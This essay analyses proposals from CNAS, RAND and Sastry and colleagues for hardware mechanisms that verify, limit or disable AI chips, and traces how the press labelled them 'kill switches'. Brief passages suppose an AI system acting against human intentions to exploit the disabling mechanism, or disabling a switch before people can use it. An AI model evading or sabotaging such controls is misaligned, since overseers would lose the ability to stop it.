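# The "kill switch" label and the public reception of AI chip governance proposals

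## What are AI chip governance mechanisms, and which could switch a chip off?

AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since January 2024, researchers and lawmakers have proposed building features into these chips that would report a chip's location, limit what it can do, or stop it working without a valid licence. Supporters usually call such a feature a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). A HEM is a security feature in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) that helps enforce or verify a rule about the chip's use. Early papers also use the term "on-chip governance". Journalists, opponents, Chinese officials and Nvidia have often said "kill switch" or "backdoor" instead.

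A kill switch, broadly defined, is any means by which someone other than the chip's operator can stop or slow the chip. The shut-off can happen by command, when an outside party sends an order, or by lapse, when an outside party does not renew a permission. Some of the proposed features fit this definition, some clearly do not, and location verification may or may not, depending on how engineers build it. It therefore makes little sense to accept or reject the label for all of them at once.

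### Why regulators turned to chips

Very few firms can make AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and some others for manufacturing equipment, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Chips are also physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on them affect few other chips. The US Department of Commerce took advantage of this control over supply in October 2022, when it restricted exports of AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Enforcement has been weakest after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for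 a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving an exported chip to a place or user for which it was not authorised is called diversion. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives an estimate of 100,000 chips diverted to China in one year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

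With the October 2023 rules, the department also asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large models, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. Much of the early work on HEMs responds to that request. Washington has since loosened its policy. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters can apply for licences to sell a class of chips just below the frontier to China, provided they document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. This probably weakens the case for HEMs in one way, because fewer prohibitions leave less to smuggle, but strengthens it in another, because licence conditions achieve little unless somebody can check them after delivery.

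### Remote attestation

Several of the other mechanisms rely on remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the firmware it runs. The chip holds a private key, and an outside verifier has the matching public key. The verifier sends a random challenge. The chip measures its firmware, signs the measurement and the challenge with the private key, and sends back the result. If the signature matches the public key, the reply came from that chip, and because the challenge was new, the reply can't have been recorded earlier. Remote attestation is already available commercially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as having keys fused into the chip at manufacture and a start-up check that admits only signed firmware.

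The proof is reliable only if the key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an owner can read the key and copy it to a second chip, the second chip can answer in place of the first. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead of stored keys, and report re-identification accuracy of up to 100% in small-scale tests.

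Attestation by itself does not switch a chip off, whatever the result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares it with the registers that mobile networks keep of stolen phones. A phone sends its identification number to the network, and the operator refuses service if the number is on the blocklist. A regulator could add a similar refusal to a chip's attestation, but that would be a separate mechanism, and a critic who calls attestation a kill switch would need to point to it.

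### Ping-based location verification

Location verification checks roughly where a chip is. GPS seems the obvious tool, but reception inside a data centre is poor, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake the signal for about $200. The favoured alternative uses the travel time of a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if *T* is the one-way time in milliseconds, the chip lies at most

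*D* = 200 × *T* kilometres

from the landmark. Take an illustrative case in which the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the challenge went out. That is a round trip, so the signal spent at most half a millisecond on each leg, and 200 × 0.5 gives 100 km. The chip is within 100 km of the server. It may be a good deal closer, since the chip needs some time to compute its signature and cables seldom run straight. A verifier who worries about radio or satellite links can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The circle then grows to 150 km and no cheat can beat it. IAPS warns, though, that honest chips might often answer too slowly to pass under this stricter bound, perhaps in more than half of cases.

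A reply is useful mainly when it is fast, because that shows the chip is near. A nearby chip can also reply slowly. IAPS traced a packet that traveled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It also gives an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai of 356 milliseconds, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. In the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a circle with a radius of 35,600 km, which takes in the whole Earth. The method is therefore best at ruling places out. In CNAS's example, a server in Australia pings chips sold to Indonesia, and a reply that arrives too quickly to have come from China shows that the chip is not there.

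Evasion is possible. An owner can slow replies down to widen the circle, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden country if its replies cannot rule that out. Speeding replies up is more of a problem where the verifier infers position from ordinary internet delays, because a private fibre line is faster than the public network. IAPS estimated that leasing such a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a state could afford and a large smuggling ring probably could too.

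The defenders' costs are modest too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the firmware at less than $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* breaks the second figure down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Developers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed it is building its own. Avellar and Grunewald note a major limitation, which is that the method works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion while the chips are still in a crate.

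Whether location verification can switch a chip off depends on whether the hardware acts on the result, which the term itself doesn't specify. Avellar and Grunewald describe their mechanisms as designed to detect violations rather than to enforce compliance on their own. That is accurate when the server does the timing, because the server only learns a distance and people decide whether to investigate. But an endnote in CNAS's working paper describes a second arrangement, with much the same measurement, in which the chip sends the ping, times the reply itself, and throttles its own performance if it cannot show that it is outside a restricted region. IAPS likewise lists "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify.

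### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, and the licence runs out. It is "offline" because the chip needs no constant connection; somebody only has to deliver a file now and then. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version that uses firmware alone. Each licence names one chip, carries a licence number, and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. From there the design works as follows:

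1. On starting up, the chip searches its memory for a licence. The signature must be genuine, the chip's own ID must match, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message and does no computation until it receives one that does.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records the number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, adds the allowance to a meter, and runs normally.
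4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a little under six days at an illustrative speed of two billion cycles a second. Other versions run on calendar time, or slow the chip down instead of halting it, as Petrie's would. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, which is hardly better than nothing for anyone training a large model.

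Suppose a licence lasts 30 calendar days and a smuggler diverts the chip on day 10. The chip works for another 20 days, then stops because it has no new licence. An honest owner's identical chip also stops on day 30 if the renewal fails because the regulator's server is down or an application has gone astray, since the hardware cannot distinguish a licence that the regulator withheld from one that was delayed or lost.

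A shorter licence would trim the smuggler's 20 days, and it would trim the honest owner's margin for error along with them. Stockpiling pulls the other way. An owner with three spare 30-day licences could carry on until day 120 whatever the regulator had decided, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof of used licences before they issue more. (Petrie's metered design behaves a little differently here. The chip loses the unused part of a licence when it powers down, so a smuggler who unplugged it on day 10 would need another licence at the far end. An honest owner would need one after a power cut.)

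Offline licensing thus shuts a chip off by letting its licence lapse. CNAS's working paper says that it does not imply an "at-will remote shutdown capability", which is right in the narrow sense that nobody can order the chip in the example to stop on day 10. But if a regulator decides on day 10 that the chip should stop, it will stop by day 30. Petrie counts it as an attraction that regulators could revoke a chip's use "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". It seems fair to call this a kill switch with a delay set by the length of the licence, plus any licences the owner has saved up.

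### Limits on networking

Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. Networking limits restrict this exchange without restricting the chips themselves. O'Gara and colleagues describe two forms. In a "fixed set", chips in a predefined group, or pod, connect to one another at full speed, but traffic beyond the pod is severely limited. One proposal that Ansari cites would keep it below 1 gigabyte per second. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks another chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more than a permitted number of chips. A regulator or another trusted party can change that number later.

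The fixed set is a restriction that the buyer knows about at purchase, and no outsider has any further say in normal use. When a chip fails, however, its replacement needs permission to join the pod. O'Gara and colleagues also propose that the chips disable themselves if they detect tampering.

The adjustable cap is closer to a kill switch. The chips check the cap periodically, and if the trusted party has lowered it, they limit or shut down communication with one another. Lowering the cap to 100 chips would end a training run on 10,000, though each chip would still work on its own. It is doubtful how well either form would hold up. Owners could route data through a server's ordinary processor, or compromise a few devices and use them as a bridge between pods. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.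 Ansari also rates limits built into the chip as speculative.

### Remote disablement

Remote disablement is what most people would picture on hearing "kill switch". It can work by command, where the chip shuts off when it receives an order, or by lapse, where it shuts off when messages stop arriving. IAPS mentions the command form in passing, saying that regulators might one day remotely lock down chips in restricted places. A smuggler can block the order by keeping the chip off the internet or filtering its traffic. With the lapse form, blocking messages would shut the chip off.

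That is probably why the more detailed designs switch a chip off when its authorisation lapses. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a security module that blocks the chip if its operating licence or firmware is out of date. Requiring current firmware would also give some leverage to whoever issues the updates. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which halts an essential operation if it lacks current authorisation. Ansari likens such a block to a "deadman's switch". As of April 2026, Ansari listed these off-switches, and remote disablement in general, as ideas that still need research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

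### Four questions for judging the label

"Kill switch" is a fair label for a proposal only if the feature can stop or slow the chip. If it can, the label's fairness also depends on who decides to do so, whether the operator knows about the feature and has consented to it, and what happens when the chip receives no signal. The two kinds of shut-off differ on the last point, because a chip that receives no signal keeps running under a command design but eventually stops under a lapse design.

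| Mechanism | Can it stop or slow the chip? | Who decides? | Does the operator know and consent? | What if no signal comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | No | The verifier judges the proof but has no control over the chip | Knows, if the maker documents it; a buyer may have to accept it | The chip runs on; the verifier has no proof |
| Location verification, timed by the server | No | A regulator or chipmaker decides whether to investigate | Knows, if disclosed; may be a condition of export | The chip runs on; the verifier cannot rule out diversion |
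| Location verification with region locking | Yes | Whoever sets the permitted regions | Knows, if disclosed; may be a condition of export | The chip stops or slows |
| Offline licensing | Yes, by lapse | Whoever issues licences | Knows, because the operator must load them; consent may be thin | The chip runs until the licence expires, then stops or slows |
| Networking limit, fixed set | It limits clusters from the start | The maker, before sale | Knows at purchase | No change |
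| Networking limit, adjustable cap | It can slow or break up a cluster; single chips still work | Whoever authorises changes to the cap | Knows the cap exists; may not agree to a change | Depends on whether the last cap stays in force |
| Remote disablement by command | Yes | Whoever can send a valid order | Depends on disclosure and terms of sale | The chip runs on |
| Remote disablement by lapse | Yes | Whoever renews the permission | Depends on disclosure and terms of sale | The chip stops or slows when the permission expires |

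Consent is the hardest to judge. A buyer who cannot get the chip without the feature has agreed to it only as a condition of sale. For chips that customers already own, Petrie suggests that governments could compel a firmware update, or make it a requirement for keeping favourable export treatment or a warranty. An operator in that position knows about the feature but may still object to it.

Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of them, to sign each licence, to guard against a stolen signing key. Under a lapse design, this also makes it easier to stop a chip, because any group large enough to block the signatures can let the licence run out. If every signature is necessary, one regulator can do it alone. Ansari mentions the opposite rule, which would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but says that nobody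 has designed it in detail. A promise of "multi-party control" could mean either rule, although they protect the operator to very different degrees.

### Kill switch, backdoor and spyware

"Kill switch", "backdoor" and "spyware" refer to different worries, though people in the debate often conflate them. A kill switch can stop a chip from running. A backdoor is a hidden or undocumented way into a system that bypasses its normal security. Spyware collects information about a user and passes it to someone else without the user's knowledge.

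A chip can have a kill switch, a backdoor or spyware without having the other two. An offline licence that the maker documents and the buyer accepts is a kill switch, but it needs no secret access, and in its simplest form the regulator learns little beyond the chip's ID. A hidden login that let the maker read a customer's data would be a backdoor even if it could never halt the chip. Openly disclosed, server-timed pings are none of the three. They reveal the chip's rough distance from the server and nothing about the work it is doing. If the maker ran the same pings in secret, they would be a mild kind of spyware. A secret shut-off command would be both a kill switch and a backdoor.

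People use "backdoor" more loosely than this, evidently applying it even to disclosed access when they object to who holds the key. One example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. CNAS's working paper cites it as the kind of mechanism to avoid, because it had a built-in "back door" through which officials could reach private data. The government had announced this access, and the complaint was about eavesdropping, not about phones being disabled.

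The distinction matters for understanding both the proposals and the attacks on them. In January 2024 CNAS wrote that on-chip governance does not require "secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors'", and in the same report proposed the module that blocks a chip without a current licence. The two are consistent because the denial covers spyware and backdoors, but not kill switches.

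## What did the 2024 proposals say about disabling chips?

CNAS published the proposal for that module on 8 January 2024, in a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Ten days later, Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from RAND, a US policy research organisation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* on 14 February. It surveyed a much wider field, and disabling chips was a small part of it.

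All three texts describe shut-off by lapse, in which a chip stops or slows down when a licence runs out. *Computing Power* goes further and considers something close to shut-off by command. It also uses the words "kill switches" in a passage about risks. The texts differ a good deal in how firmly they support the idea of disabling chips.

### CNAS and the operating licence

Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that export controls broad enough to work also hurt American chipmakers and push other countries to build supply chains without American parts, and that smugglers get around the controls anyway. They reasoned that if chips could enforce some of the rules, the US government could restrict particular users and uses and leave the rest of a market open.

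The 2024 proposals included two tools, verification and operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user prove a claim about a job, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over sensitive data. A "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of the processor, makes the claim hard to fake. Operating licences are the means of enforcement, and the proposals compare them to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

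An operating licence would be useful, they write, if the owner turned out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user "refuses to participate in a legally required verification process". The case of the uncooperative user matters more for the kill-switch label. It has nothing to do with smuggling, and it could in principle catch an American company that bought its chips lawfully and then declined to report a training run. (The authors do mention a White House order of October 2023 that required such reports for very large runs, though they don't connect it with disabling chips.)

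The security module would go into every high-performance data-centre AI chip, wherever the buyer was, but would require an operating licence only "where applicable". A chip in a Virginia data centre might never need a licence, but it still would not run on outdated firmware. The proposal presents this as an advantage because users would have to install security patches. Consumer graphics chips would mostly stay outside the scheme unless export controls were later extended to them.

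The proposal separates installing the module from using it. Once governments have mandated the features, it says, "they need not be used immediately", and the same hardware could serve new policies as the need arose. That flexibility is much of the proposal's appeal to regulators, but it is probably the main difficulty for buyers, who can read this year's licence terms but not those that will apply in three years.

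The proposal leaves open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key. Petrie, who built on it a few months later, thought that chipmakers should not decide whether to approve a licence, because they might be reluctant to refuse one for fear of bad publicity. They could still deliver approved licences from their own servers.

None of CNAS's six formal recommendations calls for the government to start withholding licences. One asks the White House to set up a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to get the mechanisms built into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. Another would offer firms greater access to markets if they built in specified security features. The Commerce Department might, for example, promise to relax its presumption against exports to lower-risk customers in China. The rest concern research funding, security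 testing, cooperation with allies and an early start by chip firms. Outside these recommendations, however, CNAS suggests using firmware updates in the short term to put an early version of the operating licence on exported chips, as a precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. It estimates that properly hardened hardware would take 18 months to four years.

The CNAS (2024) press release listed the report's six recommendations and mentioned protecting user privacy, but it left out operating licences and blocked chips. The report's own summary does discuss both. It presents the operating licence as one of two preferred forms of on-chip governance and the blocking module as the core of the example design.

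On security, the summary and recommendations deal mainly with users who try to defeat the mechanism. The paper acknowledges that manufacturers do not usually build commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and it calls for a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips. The summary and recommendations say much less about the possibility that whoever issues the licences might abuse that position. They set no limits on the grounds for refusing a renewal and provide for no notice period or appeal.

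### RAND's exemption offer

In the subtitle of their working paper, Kulp and colleagues offer "Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" under two entries on the US export control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The wording follows the Commerce Department's request of October 2023. Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces the subtitle and abstract.

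Under the exemption offer, a company might ship a chip without an export licence if the chip either carried a fixed-set networking limit or depended on offline licences, which permit a chip's use after it has shipped. Chipmakers could then make sales that the controls would otherwise forbid, and foreign buyers would be choosing between a restricted chip and no chip.

*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) opposed the idea but described the mechanisms in some detail. By Castro's account, RAND meant them to complement export controls, not replace them. That is consistent with the title of RAND's paper if the controls still apply to chips without such features.

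The chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government, would issue RAND's offline licences, each covering a certain number of calculations. Castro gives the example of Nvidia selling 10,000 chips to a technology company in India. If the company resold them to a Chinese firm, or provided computing to the Chinese military, Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licences. In the military case, the chips would have stayed in the Indian data centre. Licences could therefore be refused because of how a customer used the chips as well as where the chips went, as with the CNAS operating licence.

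Castro writes that the refusal would leave the chips "useless". A year later, O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, put it less starkly, writing that the chip would shut down "or operate only at a reduced capacity". How much a chip could still do at reduced capacity depends on the task. Ansari says the RAND scheme would cut performance to 1% of normal. At that speed, a 90-day training run would take nearly 25 years, but a small task might still be practical.

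RAND's licence counts calculations, so the delay before a shut-off depends on how heavily the chip is used. An illustrative licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations on an H100 would last about 12 days at the chip's peak of 990 trillion operations a second, a figure that Sastry and colleagues use. It would last about 39 days at 30% of peak, their assumption for actual training, and indefinitely if the chip sat unused in a warehouse. A regulator who wanted to stop a diverted chip would therefore have no fixed shut-off date, but would know how many more operations the chip could perform, which is arguably more useful for limiting the training of large models.

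The fixed set was meant for a different kind of export. Castro explains that it would let American companies sell small clusters, or devices such as gaming consoles that contain advanced chips, while making it hard for a buyer to combine them into a supercomputer. He calls it much narrower than offline licensing and "significantly less controversial". A fixed set needs no renewal, so a government that wanted the exemption without a kill switch could have adopted only that half of the proposal.

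RAND's abstract is mostly about attacks on the mechanisms and how to counter them. Rohlf (2024) reviewed the RAND and CNAS papers together, found their solutions similar, and compared them to digital rights management, the technical locks that film and game companies put on their products. In the common design he outlines, the chip would also report its usage to whoever granted the licence, which would leave the operator with less privacy than the simplest form of offline licensing.

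### Remote enforcement in *Computing Power*

Lennart Heim co-wrote the RAND paper and was a primary author of *Computing Power*, which may be why some of their mechanisms are similar. *Computing Power* presents its mechanisms more tentatively, however. Nineteen people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere wrote it, and they disagreed about which of its twelve illustrative mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They describe many of them as "sketches of possible directions" and warn more strongly that enforcement through the hardware is "highly speculative" and unproven.

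One of the sketches, "hardware-based remote enforcement", would put a small processor on the chip to hold a signed digital certificate. A regulator would periodically renew the chip's authorisation, and new rules would arrive as firmware updates. The chipmaker could administer the system. An expired or illegitimate licence "would cause the chip to not work, or reduce its performance".

The mechanism described so far shuts a chip off when its licence lapses. But the passage begins with regulators who might need to disable chips that break the rules, and it later discusses the dangers of a mechanism "to disable the device remotely". Sastry and colleagues do not describe an order that would do this, and they may have meant only a refusal to renew the licence. However, they suggest reserving remote enforcement for situations such as those "where rapid enforcement is particularly valuable". This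 points towards a command, since waiting three weeks for a licence to expire would not be rapid.

They use export controls as their worked example, but they have in mind catastrophic risk from AI systems, which would involve domestic developers too. A footnote adds that chipmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service. A customer might well be surprised that a contract dispute could end with the supplier switching off hardware the customer owns. The mechanism would also keep working "regardless of who owns it", so a second-hand buyer would be subject to an arrangement that only the original buyer had agreed to.

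Few owners would be affected. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude consumer hardware and focus on industrial-scale computing. They calculated that a training run at the reporting threshold in the White House order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, which is more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford.

The clearest example of shut-off on demand in *Computing Power* requires no special chip. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, could make large-scale access conditional on a developer's compliance with safety rules and cut it off "at any time" if they detected possible violations. The paper proposes that regulators set the conditions, because cloud companies have a financial reason to be lenient. A chip mechanism extends roughly the same power to machines that a developer owns and keeps on its own premises.

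Although Sastry and colleagues had helped to promote remote enforcement, they warned that criminals, hostile states or an AI system acting against human intentions could use the disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure. Such an attack could cause large financial losses or, in some scenarios, endanger human life. Their chapter on risks refers to "remote enforcement mechanisms like kill switches" and cites a 2010 conference paper on smart electricity grids called *Who Controls the off Switch?* Their paper appeared the month before Castro's article, so supporters of compute governance were already using the term for much the same thing as their critics.

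They also proposed safeguards of a kind missing from CNAS's recommendations. They said governments should impose controls in advance only where the harm would be too great to remedy afterwards, and should review the thresholds at least once a year. They also wanted the law to provide protections such as public consultation on new rules, judicial review and inspectors within the regulator. A company whose licence had lapsed through a clerical error could then complain, although its chips might stand idle while it waited for an answer.

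### The comparison with nuclear locks

The most drastic idea in *Computing Power* is to divide control of a metaphorical "start switch" for individual training runs among several parties, such as a government regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Each party would examine the job a developer submitted and, if satisfied, add a cryptographic signature. The chips would begin processing only when they had every signature. Sastry and colleagues think only extreme scenarios might justify such a system.

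The proposals cite the permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent. These locks keep a weapon unusable until several authorised people have agreed to unlock it. A training run would likewise be off by default until everyone whose approval is necessary has given it, so one person's mistake or bad intent would not be enough to activate either.

The comparison with nuclear weapons makes locking chips look better than it is. A government locks its own weapons to prevent misuse by its own people, whereas chip locks would let outsiders disable machines they don't own. A government also loses nothing when a weapon stays locked through years of peace, but a company with thousands of idle chips loses money every day.

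A rule that every party must sign gives each one a veto, as with jointly signed licences. Suppose each of five parties wrongly refuses one legitimate job in twenty, independently of the others. All five would then approve only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, of legitimate jobs. If any three signatures were enough, wrongful refusals would block only about 0.1% of legitimate jobs, but three careless or captured parties could approve a dangerous run over the other two's objections. Sastry and colleagues describe the dilemma without numbers. They argue that shared control stops a lone developer from taking a risk on everyone's behalf, but could also put "enormous power" in the hands of each party with a veto.

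The signatories would also need information about a training run to judge it, and the developer may regard the details as trade secrets. The paper suggests research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing the data behind it.

This design is less clearly a kill switch than an expiring licence is. It controls whether a job starts, and the proposal describes no way to interrupt one already running. It still qualifies under a broad definition, because outsiders could keep the chips from doing the work their operator wants. In one way it is stricter than offline licensing, since each permission covers a single job and the operator has no stock of unused licences to fall back on.

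### How prominent was the shut-off?

Applied to the mechanisms in the three texts, the four questions for judging the label give these answers:

| Mechanism | Can it stop or slow the chip? | Who decides? | Does the operator know and consent? | What if no signal comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, operating licence | Yes, by lapse; outdated firmware also blocks the chip | The manufacturer or a regulator | Knows about the module; may not know future licence terms | The chip stops when the licence expires |
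| RAND, offline licensing | Yes, by lapse | The chipmaker or a third party, such as the US government | Knows; accepts it as the price of an exempt chip | The chip stops or slows once it has used its allowance |
| RAND, fixed set | It limits clusters from the start | The maker, before sale | Knows; accepts it as the price of an exempt chip | No change |
| Sastry and colleagues, remote enforcement | Yes, by lapse and perhaps by command | A regulator; the chipmaker may administer it | Depends on disclosure; later owners inherit it | The chip stops or slows when the licence expires |
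| Sastry and colleagues, multi-party control | It can keep a job from starting | Every signatory | Knows, because each job needs approval; the law could impose it | The job does not start |

RAND gave shut-off by lapse the most prominence, since offline licensing was one of only two mechanisms that Kulp and colleagues chose to study. It was nearly as central to the CNAS report, which also urged the government to have the necessary hardware built. *Computing Power* comes closest to shut-off by command but is the least committed of the three, giving the idea only a few of its more than seventy pages and repeatedly warning about it.

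The term "kill switch" is a poor guide to what the proposals contained. It does not appear in CNAS's summary or recommendations, although the module they describe can block a chip. Longterm Wiki lists "kill switches" among the mechanisms that RAND analysed, but that is the wiki's own wording. RAND's abstract, on the same page, uses only the term "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms".

Readers who favoured the idea readily recognised it in the two January papers. Petrie read both as proposing offline licensing, and he described a use well beyond preventing smuggling. If a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, he wrote, regulators could delay licences "more broadly". Chips would then stop working for many owners who had broken no rule.

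## How did the press and early critics come to speak of kill switches?

Petrie's scenario, in which regulators stop chips because an AI system has turned out to be dangerous, also interested the technology press most in early 2024. CNAS and RAND had written chiefly about export controls, but reporters wrote about doomsday and Skynet, and their stories brought "kill switch" into the headlines. In March, a critic of the two January papers used the term for a different worry, that Washington could shut down computers belonging to companies abroad.

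### "Doomsday" in Wired

In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) covered the CNAS proposal for *Wired* on 25 January. The passages that CNAS reposted on its website do not mention a kill switch. Knight wrote that a government or an international regulator could issue licences, and could cut off access to AI training by refusing to issue a new one. This is close to the CNAS summary, except that CNAS named the manufacturer first among those who might renew a licence, and its security module would block a chip from all work, not only from training.

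The headline strays further from the CNAS report. "Etching" suggests a fixed rule, whereas much of the appeal for CNAS was that officials could change the rules with a software update. "Doomsday" also overstates the summary, which is about surveillance, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and presents export enforcement as the promising early use. But Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, had given Knight some grounds for the word. He said that designers could set things up so that "you can only deploy a model if you've run a particular evaluation" and scored well enough, for example on safety. The CNAS summary mentions rules on deployment only as a later application and describes no such test.

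Fist also compared the idea to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests, which let governments check that others are keeping to a treaty. Because a seismometer can't prevent a test, the comparison suits the verification half of the CNAS proposal much better than the operating licence. As evidence that the technology was within reach, Knight cited a demonstration that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and the start-up Mithril Security had built in November 2023. It used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, whereas a licence for an AI chip would have to lock the chip itself.

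### From "remote disabling" to "kill switches"

Three Cambridge institutes co-led *Computing Power*, and the university's press office announced it on 14 February. The announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, opened with a global registry of AI chips. Further down, it mentioned "remote disabling of AI chips in extreme circumstances" in half a sentence and noted that the authors regarded their suggestions as "exploratory". The trade site Verdict opened its report similarly, with hardware as a target for regulation.

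The Register, a British technology news site, focused more on disabling the chips. On 16 February, Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches* reproduced a long extract from the Register article for discussion. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* also credited The Register, so at least two of the headlines probably came from one story. In the extract, The Register wrote that the researchers had suggested baking kill switches into the silicon to prevent malicious uses. It then quoted the paper's passage on digital certificates at length. Readers who got that far would have learned, correctly, that the chip stops or slows down when its licence expires.

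The Register's wording before the quotation is less reliable. Sastry and colleagues had used the term "kill switches" in a passage about risks, and they noted in a footnote that remote enforcement need not be "baked in" to hardware, because data-centre software could do the same job. The Register reported their concern that a badly implemented switch might attract criminals, but they had warned more broadly that attackers could exploit the mere presence of a way to disable the chip remotely.

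The headlines also gave a poor idea of how much of the paper concerned disabling chips. Four of its twelve illustrative mechanisms would help governments see who has computing power, for example through the chip registry or reports from cloud companies. Another four would change who gets it, for example through an international research project modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. None of these eight could disable a chip. Of the four enforcement mechanisms, only remote enforcement would let a regulator stop a chip already running on its owner's premises. The Register's full article gave a fairer picture than Slashdot's headline because it covered the registry and the allocation of computing power quite fully.

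PC Gamer's headline added that the switches would prevent "that whole Skynet thing", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Its attribution to "several academic institutions" is wrong, because the paper's title page says that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer, or even the author's agreement with every claim. The article explained the expiring licence accurately and called such restrictions "prudent". It did not mention that the paper warned about attacks on the mechanism and called the whole approach speculative and unproven.

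PC Gamer also combined two separate mechanisms when it described a kill switch "agreed upon and regulated by multiple bodies". In the paper, a regulator renews a chip's licence, while agreement among several bodies is a separate proposal for approving individual training runs. The combined version sounds more reassuring than a switch controlled by one regulator. PC Gamer hoped the switch would help with a problem that had come up in the House of Lords, where Microsoft and Meta executives avoided saying whether they could recall an unsafe AI model. Sastry and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Once a company has trained a model, people can run it on much cheaper hardware, which controls on AI chips would not reliably cover.

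HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* kept more of the caveats. It said that some of the ideas might not be feasible, and that a switch could be a "juicy target" for hackers or let governments shut down projects they disliked. But its account of the mechanism is the least accurate of the three. HotHardware described a kill switch that would check "the legitimacy of an AI" and shut it down if it began misbehaving, and presented the digital certificate as an additional proposal. In the paper these are one mechanism, and the regulator checks whether the chips' operator is following the rules. The hardware would not detect a misbehaving model, and Sastry and colleagues had written in another footnote that there is "no mechanism that differentiates 'good AI' from 'bad AI.'"

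The idea of using chips to stop a dangerous AI did not come only from the press. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* later argued for such a device partly because ordinary methods of AI development might produce power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. The device would work indirectly, since people would first have to discover the danger and then withhold authorisation from the chips of whoever was training or running such systems.

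Many Slashdot readers nevertheless argued about whether a clever AI would disable the switch before anyone could use it, or whether somebody could just cut the power. One objected that the researchers were describing digital rights management, not a kill switch, since the purpose was to stop an overseas owner from using a chip he had already bought, in a country where the United States did not control the power supply. This described what CNAS and RAND wanted better than any of the headlines did. Rohlf made the same comparison in April, in a technical critique that never uses the words "kill switch". The two descriptions are compatible, though, because a licence that stops a product when it lapses is a form of digital rights management that also lets an outsider turn the product off.

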